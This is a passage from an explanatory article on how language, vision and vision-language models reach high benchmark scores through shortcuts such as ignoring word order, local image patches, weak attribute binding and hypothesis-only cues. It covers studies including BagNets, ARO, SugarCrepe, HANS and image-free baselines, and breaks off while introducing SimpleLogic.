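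Whitammer and colleagues then used GLUE, a collection of nine tests of English understanding that was the standard way to compare language models for some years. They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer from Google, on normal text and tested it on the original sentences, randomly shuffled sentences, and shuffled sentences that the procedure had put back in a likely order.

| GLUE task | Original order | Random order | Recovered order |
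|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 (is a review sentence favorable?) | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

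The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for CoLA, where they are correlations on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). BERT does use word order, since random shuffling lowered its scores by 8 to 18 points on the five tasks other than CoLA. But the recovered order, which contains no information beyond the bag of words, restored most of the lost points on four of those tasks. It restored a little under half on SST-2, which fits the larger gaps that Cunha and colleagues found for sentiment.

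CoLA is an expected exception. Many of its sentences are ungrammatical in every order. When a grammatical order exists, searching for the most probable sentence tends to correct the error the model is supposed to detect.

These scores are a lower bound on what is possible without the original word order, since a better search might recover more. A simple bag-of-words classifier might not do as well, because the procedure relied on GPT-2, which had learned typical English word order from an enormous amount of ordinary text.

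The procedure also did not always preserve the meaning. It changed a Wikipedia sentence about an essay in which Mao Zedong developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin into one about an essay in which Marx and Lenin developed a thesis of Mao's. A topic classifier would still work as well on the changed sentence, but a reader who wanted to know who influenced whom would get the wrong answer.

If words alone usually predict the label, training gives order-sensitive models little pressure to learn anything else. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, tested this by dividing datasets so that the most telling keywords in the test texts never appeared in the training texts. In a dataset of scientific abstracts, for example, the robotics papers used for training might mention "motion planning" while those used for testing mention "simultaneous localization".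 FastText, which averages word vectors, fell from 66.8% on an ordinary random split to 43.8% on this one. A bidirectional LSTM, which has access to word order, fell from 67.8% to 46.5%. The ability to represent order therefore improved the LSTM's score over FastText's by only one point on the random split and 2.7 points on the harder one.

### Training on shuffled text

One popular explanation for the success of models like BERT was that they had learned grammar during pretraining, by predicting missing words in billions of sentences. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this explanation by pretraining RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on text without grammar. They used books and Wikipedia, but moved every word in each sentence to a random new position. They then fine-tuned the model on unshuffled examples of each task.

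For comparison, the researchers also trained a version on normal text but without position embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position. Without them, a transformer of this type is a complex bag-of-words model that cannot use word order.

| Test | Pretrained on normal text | Pretrained on shuffled text | Normal text, no position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
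| QNLI | 92.5% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling lowered the average score by only 3.3 points. The drop was under 5 points even on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, whose designers swapped words to make order matter. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words tend to occur together, and much less by teaching it grammar.

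The model could still have learned about order from the fine-tuning examples, so Sinha and colleagues shuffled those as well. Accuracy barely fell on QNLI and on a test of duplicate questions, so these tasks need little information about order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, especially PAWS, RTE and CoLA, so the models had been learning to use order during fine-tuning on those tasks. The version without position embeddings could not learn order this way, which helps explain its score of 57.2% on PAWS.

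The models differed much more on a direct test of grammar than on GLUE. Before any fine-tuning, Sinha and colleagues tested the models on choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb in sentences from Wikipedia. The model pretrained on normal text chose correctly 91% of the time and the one pretrained on shuffled text 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) objected in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text had kept some of its order. They trained a simple classifier to take the same models' internal representations of two words in a normal sentence and predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the model trained on normal text, 72% for the model trained on shuffled text and 50% for the model without position embeddings. The model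 trained on shuffled text had therefore learned to use word positions, even though shuffling was supposed to make them meaningless.

They traced this largely to when the words were shuffled. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this split. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in order, so the model could learn that neighboring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

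When Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled after the split, the signal was weaker but still present. They attribute the remaining signal to sentence length. Some words are typical of short sentences, like "thank" in "thank you", so a word gives some indication of how near the end of the sentence is. To check this, they generated artificial text by drawing words at random. The position embeddings showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

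They also objected to the choice of tests. Shuffled pretraining lowered scores by less than 2 points on average on two tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, but by about 8 on a group of other tasks. One of these was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the context equally well, so a model has to work out who did the explaining. The normal model scored 62.9%, the shuffled one 55.7% and the one without position embeddings 52.7%, with 50% for guessing. The shuffled model kept less than half of the normal model's margin over chance. WinoGrande was filtered to remove examples that simple word associations could solve, as was ReCoRD, a reading test on which the shuffled model lost 12 points.

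Sinha and colleagues' main point about evaluation still holds. A high GLUE score is poor evidence that a model learned grammar in pretraining, because a model that chose verb forms little better than chance scored almost as high. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found that the same models were also about equally good at word analogies. Shuffling sometimes lowered the score slightly and sometimes raised it.

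The broader claim that word order in pretraining matters little holds only for tests like these. How much the model achieved without word order is also less certain than it first seemed, because Ravishankar and colleagues did not repeat the GLUE experiment with a full-size model trained on more thoroughly shuffled text. Nor did the experiment show that an order-blind architecture would be good enough. The model trained on shuffled text could represent word order and learned some of it in fine-tuning. The model that could not represent word order scored nearly 19 points below the normal model on GLUE.

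## Image models that ignore how parts are arranged

An image model can treat a photo as a collection of small patches and ignore where each one was, much as a bag-of-words model ignores word order. In 2019, a model of this kind came within three points of a standard network on ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition. Models that match whole images to captions can represent arrangement, but they often confuse "a blue square and an orange triangle" with "an orange square and a blue triangle", and their results on the usual tests gave little sign of this.

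### Classifying photos one patch at a time

ImageNet contains photos from 1,000 categories. The scores below are top-5 accuracy, the share of photos for which the correct category is among the model's five best guesses.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNets, a family of networks made by modifying a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50. Many of ResNet-50's filters cover 3×3 positions, so each layer combines information from neighboring positions, and after enough layers a single value can depend on most of the image. BagNets replace most of these filters with 1×1 filters, which combine nothing across positions, so no value inside the network depends on an area larger than 9, 17 or 33 pixels square, depending on the version. The images are 224 pixels square, so even a 33-pixel patch covers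 about 2% of one.

The network turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 numbers, g(p), and a set of weights w for each category c turns that list into a score. The score of the whole image is the average over its n patches:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_c \cdot g(p_i)$$

Rearranging the patches only reorders the terms of the sum, so a patch's position in the image doesn't affect a BagNet's output. The model can still use the arrangement of details inside a patch, such as the lines around an eye.

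A BagNet can't use combinations of distant patches either. Suppose the task is to decide whether the shapes at the two ends of an image match. Together, an image with two circles and an image with two squares contain the same patches as the two images with one circle and one square. Adding up patch scores fails for the same reason that adding up word weights failed on "not bad". Brendel and Bethge's example is an image of five unconnected wheels, which would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photo of a bicycle.

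| Model | Largest area it can treat as a unit | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best bag-of-features models before deep learning | small patches | 75% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 pixels | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, a standard network | most or all of the image | 90.1% |

BagNet-17 did about as well as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for image recognition in 2012. The highest-scoring patches show how. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the photo. BagNets recognized book jackets mostly by the text on them, so they mistook T-shirts and websites for book jackets. A BagNet labeled one photo of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like those of a green apple.

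BagNets are limited by their architecture, so more training data would not remove the limit. Their score is a lower bound on what a model can achieve on ImageNet without using the overall arrangement of the parts. Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to find the same bound on other tests, and varying the patch size to show how large a region each task requires.

### How closely standard networks resembled BagNets

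VGG-16 and ResNet-50 can represent relationships between distant parts of an image, but Brendel and Bethge found signs that they made limited use of those relationships. In one experiment, they scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserved the statistics of each image's local features. Many of the scrambled images were hard for people to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm does not work for ResNets, so this result may not extend to them.

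Another experiment tested several networks. If a network adds up evidence from separate patches, blanking out several distant patches together should lower its score by the sum of the drops from blanking out each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which combined distant patches more.

The researchers also blanked out the 100 small squares that mattered most to a BagNet, about 13% of the image. On average, this reduced the probability of the network's top category to about 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.37 for the deeper ResNet-152. The effect on the ResNets was smaller when the squares were chosen by four standard methods for finding the important parts of an image, even though those methods had access to the network under test. So the same small regions mattered to both kinds of network, but this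 doesn't prove that they combined the regions in the same way.

Brendel and Bethge conclude that networks can do well on ImageNet using local features alone, so they don't have to learn how parts fit together. Networks that don't learn this are limited by their training task, whereas a BagNet is limited by its architecture.

### Texture or fine-scale shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), including Brendel and Bethge, reported a related finding that became the usual description of what these networks learn. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, they tested people and networks on images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, people mostly answered "cat", while the networks mostly classified it as an elephant.

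Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "textures" also contained color and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture category more of the image. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. A network's choice between two conflicting cues also doesn't show how much it needs either one in an ordinary photo.

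Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one type of information at a time from 800 photos in 16 broad categories. They cut each photo into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the color. The table shows the share of original accuracy kept by each network and by the group of 20 people.

| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
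|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost far more performance from the 6×6 shuffle than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on local shape. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "texture", which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* can be thought of as "shape at a fine scale".

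These results are consistent with the BagNet scores. The pieces of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts run through almost every 33-pixel patch and would also remove most of the evidence a BagNet-33 uses. The 3×3 shuffle disrupts the overall arrangement but leaves much more local detail intact, and the basic ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy on it. People lost just 3%, so sorting photos into these 16 categories hardly requires the overall arrangement.

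The study does change the explanation. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but one kept 28% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle and the other kept 62%, so the difference must come from training. Some of that gain may be superficial, since modern training methods alter images in ways that can resemble the shuffling. The content of the data also matters. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical and aerial images and found that the models trained on medical images relied more on color, while those trained on aerial images relied more on texture.

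### Matching images to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, kept about as much of its accuracy as people did in Burgert and colleagues' tests. It does much worse at identifying which object in a scene has which property, an ability called binding.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The similarity s(I, T) of an image I and a caption T is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and learns to match them. For image j, the probability of choosing the right caption is

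$$P(T_j \mid I_j) = \frac{e^{s(I_j, T_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s(I_j, T_k)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the probability favors the most similar caption. Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability, and the corresponding probability of choosing the right image for each caption.

The other captions in a batch come from unrelated images. If the image shows a horse eating grass and the alternatives describe a kitchen, a football match and a wedding cake, the word "horse" is enough to identify the right caption. Binding matters only if the batch includes something like "the grass is eating the horse". Suppose each alternative has a one-in-a-million chance of being a swapped version of the right caption, and a batch has 1,000 captions. Then only about one image in 1,000 comes with a swapped alternative. A model without binding would guess wrong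 on half of those, so it could still match 99.95% of images correctly, and learning binding would barely improve its training performance.

Web data probably contains few such pairs. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that most combinations of adjectives and nouns never appear in LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images. They also trained networks to recognize pairs of properties, such as color and shape, and tested them on new combinations. Adding more images of the same combinations did not help, but adding more varied combinations did. Each image had only one object, so the experiment did not test binding directly, but it suggests that a larger collection with the same gaps would not be enough.

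### Captions with swapped words

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested binding with a benchmark called ARO. It has more than 50,000 items, each pairing an image with a correct caption and one or more rearranged versions. In the attribute test, a model must choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP got 62% right, where guessing would give 50%. It averaged about 60% across 48 relations such as "eating" and "behind", and got 49% on "to the left of". Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on attributes but did little better than CLIP on relations.

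The researchers also checked whether models need word order to do well on the usual test, which is to find the caption that belongs to an image. They shuffled the words in every caption of two standard collections. On COCO, which has 5,000 test images, CLIP's first choice was correct for 50% of images before shuffling and 34% after. BLIP's score fell from 81% to 69%. On the smaller Flickr30k, BLIP still found the right caption 90% of the time, down from 97%.

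Yuksekgonul and colleagues call these losses marginal, which is hard to accept for CLIP because it lost about a third of its correct answers on COCO. However, the models were trained on normal captions, so some of the loss may have occurred because shuffled text was unfamiliar, not because the word order was missing. The scores after shuffling still show that a model can do well at retrieval with little use of word order.

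NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on COCO, with swapped captions and similar-looking images added to each batch to change what the model had to learn. This training raised scores from 62% to 71% on attributes and from 63% to 81% on relations. When the model had to choose the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions, its score rose from 46% to 86%.

### Wrong captions that read oddly

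A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without an image, because grass doesn't eat. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied two text-only models to ARO and similar benchmarks, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that rates how grammatical it is. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of the two beat all 17 versions of CLIP that the researchers tested.

The oddness of ARO's wrong captions casts much more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP did badly even though it could have used both the image and this oddness to reject the wrong captions, so its failure is still evidence of a problem with binding. But NegCLIP's improvement could have come from learning to recognize odd captions.

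Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, to remove this cue. They had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and made sense. For example, "a girl in a pink shirt holding a blue umbrella" becomes "a girl in a blue shirt holding a pink umbrella". They then checked the captions against the images by hand and discarded any that were true.

In the last step, the researchers balanced the remaining items. For each item, they calculated how much higher each of the two text-only models scored the correct caption than the wrong one, and used the two differences to place the item on a square grid. An item at (0.3, 0.1), whose correct caption scores higher with both models, is opposite an item at (−0.3, −0.1), whose wrong caption scores higher by the same amounts. The researchers kept equal numbers of items from each pair of opposite cells, so choosing the caption with the higher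 score is right half the time.

| Test | Guessing | Better of the two text-only models | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, swapped attributes | 50% | 83% | 63% |
| ARO, swapped relations | 50% | 62% | 54% |
| ARO, scrambled COCO captions | 20% | 74% | 45% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced object | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 50% | 50% | 75% |

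People scored between 99% and 100% on these three parts of SugarCrepe. CLIP models came close to this when the wrong caption named an object that was not in the image, a mismatch that a model can detect without binding. They did much worse when both captions named the same things.

Hsieh and colleagues then repeated the NegCLIP experiment by training CLIP further on COCO captions, with and without swapped captions as wrong answers. On swaps made in the old way, the version trained with swaps scored 94% and the version trained without them scored 69%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 76% and 71%. Most of the apparent gain in binding therefore disappeared when the wrong captions no longer read oddly. The balancing covers only the cues that the two text-only models can detect, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain.

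### Where the binding information is lost

CLIP might fail at binding because its image and caption vectors don't contain the necessary information, or because the comparison between them doesn't use it. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained simple linear classifiers to read the color of a given object from each type of vector separately. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. On combinations absent from their training, the classifiers were 96% accurate for image vectors and 100% accurate for caption vectors. But when CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colors swapped, it was right only 56% of the time.

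The paper compares the classifiers' accuracy with 12%, the result of guessing among eight colors. But a classifier could reach about 50% using a vector that recorded only which two colors were present. Koishigarina and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, with networks they had trained to identify the colors without linking them to objects. Classifiers reached 66% on those networks' image vectors and 85% on their caption vectors. The evidence for binding is therefore clear for images, but weaker for captions than the 100% accuracy suggests.

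Another experiment tested whether a single red sphere could be detected among red cubes and green spheres. The other objects already include red things and spheres, so a list of colors and shapes doesn't show whether the red sphere is there. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while matching the same images to captions did no better than chance.

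Koishigarina and colleagues then tried to repair the comparison without changing either network. They multiplied every caption vector by a matrix A, so that the similarity became

$$s(I, T) = f(I) \cdot A\,g(T)$$

where f(I) and g(T) are the original image and caption vectors. They trained only A, using swapped captions as wrong answers. On two-object scenes with new combinations, accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95%. Training all of CLIP on such captions brought it to 100%.

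The same architecture can therefore do the task with different learned values, and CLIP's failure on these simple scenes comes from what its original training required. This is less clear for real photos. The matrix raised the score on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 74%, still far below human performance, and slightly reduced accuracy at recognizing single objects. The color of a given object was also harder to read from the image vector in crowded scenes, where accuracy fell from about 90% for two objects to about 60% for many. The architecture may also impose a limit here, since one vector of fixed length has to hold everything, a constraint that matters more for search systems.

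### Tests with the image removed

Most current multimodal models feed the image into a language model along with a question, rather than reducing it to one vector for comparison with a caption. Evaluators usually test these models with questions about a picture, a diagram or a scan. They can check such a test with a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each question. Hsieh and colleagues' text-only models are an example.

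In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images, and the share was highest on medical benchmarks. The models often described the missing image in detail and based their answer on that description.

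These percentages partly reflect guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-choice questions with the images and 45% without them. It has kept 75% of its accuracy, but guessing alone gives 25%, so it has kept only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57%. The results show that the models could have got much of their score without using the images, but not that they ignore images when they have them.

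*MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. It attributes these scores to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to questions about facts that a language model has already learned. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) separates such causes by testing each item with the image hidden, the question hidden, or both hidden, leaving only the answer options.

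The most extreme result in *Mirage* comes from a model that cannot take images as input. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its architecture prevented it from seeing the X-rays, but a model that had learned the patterns in how the questions were written could answer most of them without the images.

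The way an evaluator runs the baseline also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse than when they left the image out without comment. Telling a model to guess can therefore make a benchmark look more dependent on images than it is. Different models may also answer different questions correctly without the visual input. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5-mini failed 69% of about 260,000 video questions without the video, but only 55% of the questions were failed by all three models tested.

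Some benchmarks avoid most of this leakage. Without the images, six open models scored between 1% and 9% on the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

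## Entailment judgements made without sentence structure or logic

In the task of natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it cannot be true, and "neutral" otherwise. Suppose the premise is that Bob is in his room but can't sleep because of the thunder outside. Then "Bob is awake" is an entailment, "It is sunny outside" is a contradiction, and "Bob is afraid of storms" is neutral.

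Judging entailment seems to require both grammar and logic, and in 2017 one researcher suggested that doing it perfectly would require human-level understanding of language. By then, a model that ignores word order had matched the best earlier result on the main benchmark. Classifiers that never received the premise later got two thirds of the answers right.

### Matching words across two sentences

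The order-blind model comes from Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. It starts with a vector for each word and works in three steps. For each word in one sentence, it first computes a weighted average of the words in the other sentence, giving most weight to related words, so that "sleep" might be matched mainly with "awake". A small network then compares each word with its match. Finally, the model adds up the comparisons, and another network turns the totals into a label:

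$$\beta_i=\sum_j \frac{e^{F(a_i)\cdot F(b_j)}}{\sum_k e^{F(a_i)\cdot F(b_k)}}\,b_j, \qquad v_i=G(a_i,\beta_i), \qquad \text{scores}=H\Big(\sum_i v_i,\ \sum_j w_j\Big)$$

Here a and b are the word vectors of the two sentences, and F, G and H are small networks. Each w is a comparison made in the other direction. Rearranging the words of either sentence only reorders the terms of these sums. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". These two hypotheses contain the same words, so the model has to give them the same label.

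The model scored 86.3% on SNLI, a benchmark of about 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. An LSTM-based model with about nine times as many parameters scored the same. When Parikh and colleagues added a little information about the distances between words, accuracy rose to 86.8%. Word order mattered for some items. The original model judged that a caption about horses pulling a carriage entails "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog", while two order-sensitive models got this item right. But all of these models wrongly accepted that "A band playing with fans watching" entails "A band watches the fans play."

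### Answering without the premise

The label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences are related, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. Two papers tested this with partial-input baselines, like the image-free ones for questions about pictures. Both used SNLI and MNLI, a successor with premises from fiction, letters, phone calls and other sources. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used fastText with the words and word pairs of each hypothesis as input, plus four-character strings for MNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) used an LSTM.

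| Test | Always choosing the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues found signs of several time-saving habits. To write an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or cause that the premise didn't mention. Contradictions often contained "nobody" or "no", or said that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction,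 probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample answers for a premise about two dogs running through a field were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch." "Animal" and "outdoors" became strong cues for entailment. Length was another cue, since neutral hypotheses had a median of nine words and 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

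Such cues also appear in hypotheses that crowdworkers did not write. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they examined. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, but one of the six was a dataset generated from templates, on which the classifier scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model, which also used the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar cues.

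As with the image-free tests, a hypothesis-only score doesn't show whether a full model ignores the premise. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test into "easy" questions, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. Decomposable attention scored 92.4% on the easy questions and 69.4% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, which may be too strong. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the hard questions, so decomposable attention must have got much of its 69.4% by comparing the sentences. Part of the gap could also arise because questions whose hypothesis suggests the answer are easier even for a model that compares the sentences.

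### Where word overlap gives the wrong answer

Some cues require both sentences, so a hypothesis-only baseline misses them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed about 96% of the time.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) described three heuristics that a model could base on such overlap. The last two columns of the table show how many MNLI training examples support or contradict each one.

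| A premise entails... | Example where this fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

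Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. The lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of the training examples it applies to, and the 261 exceptions are less than 0.1% of the full training set. About half of those exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by adding one more cue while keeping the heuristic.

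McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half are entailments, where the heuristics give the right answer, and half are non-entailments. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into one label, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being implausible. They trained four models on MNLI, including ESIM, which processes the words in sequence with an LSTM, SPINN, which is given a grammatical parse of each sentence, and BERT, a pretrained transformer.

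| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailments | HANS, lexical overlap fails | HANS, subsequence fails | HANS, constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models were almost always right where the heuristics work and almost always wrong where they fail, so each scored between 50% and 55% overall on HANS, about what guessing would give. People didn't show this pattern. Crowdworkers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs right, and three linguists averaged 97%.

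SPINN had the lowest score on MNLI, but on examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer, it did better than ESIM and, for one heuristic, better than BERT. BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although another researcher had found that the same pretrained model did well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues infer that training on MNLI had not taught BERT to use that information for inference.

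### The same models after more training

To separate the effects of architecture and training data, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new sentence pairs from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. The decomposable attention model scored 100% on cases where the constituent heuristic fails and 74% where the subsequence heuristic fails, but only 26% where the lexical overlap heuristic fails.

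These differences fit what decomposable attention can represent without word order. Words like "if" and "probably" are enough to identify the constituent cases. The lexical overlap cases include correct and incorrect readings of passive sentences, such as the two about the doctor and the actor, and the model cannot tell these readings apart. Before retraining, all four models made nearly the same errors on these pairs, but only decomposable attention's architecture made the errors unavoidable.

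ESIM and BERT could have reached these scores by memorizing the templates rather than learning grammar. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT still handled several of them well. But when the only passives in the extra data had incorrect hypotheses, BERT scored 0% on passives with correct ones, apparently because it had learned that passive premises never entail anything. On sentences with comparisons from another dataset, a type HANS does not cover, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

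*UNMASK* (2026) reproduced the original problem with a BERT model trained in the usual way on MNLI, which scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The paper's method for finding cues and reducing a model's reliance on them raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point. The improved HANS score had a standard deviation of 19 points across three training runs.

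Larger models no longer need to learn the task from MNLI. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which lack the later training that makes a chatbot, on HANS, SNLI, MNLI and other inference tests. The models had up to 405 billion parameters. They did poorly on HANS when given only the question, and much better with even one worked example in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues also looked at 40 of the largest model's supposed errors on MNLI and found all of them at least somewhat open to interpretation. By then, part of the gap between a model's MNLI score and 100% reflected disagreement among people about the right label.

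Models have kept relying on plausibility over structure longer for sentences with clauses nested inside each other, like "The dog the cat chased ran away." In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a Claude model without extended reasoning answered 81% of the easy questions correctly when deeply nested sentences described plausible events, but 43% when the events were implausible. With extended reasoning, the scores rose to about 95% and 92%. On the hard questions, extended reasoning raised accuracy from below 20% to about 60%.

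### Logic problems with no human authors

Writing better questions may not solve the problem, even though many cues come from people's habits. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on computer-generated problems that were unambiguous and required no knowledge of the world. A problem from their collection, SimpleLogic, might read: "Alice is smart. If smart, evil. If smart and evil, sad. Is Alice sad?" The adjectives have no meaning beyond the stated rules. Each problem has between 5 and 30 adjectives and takes at most six steps of reasoning.

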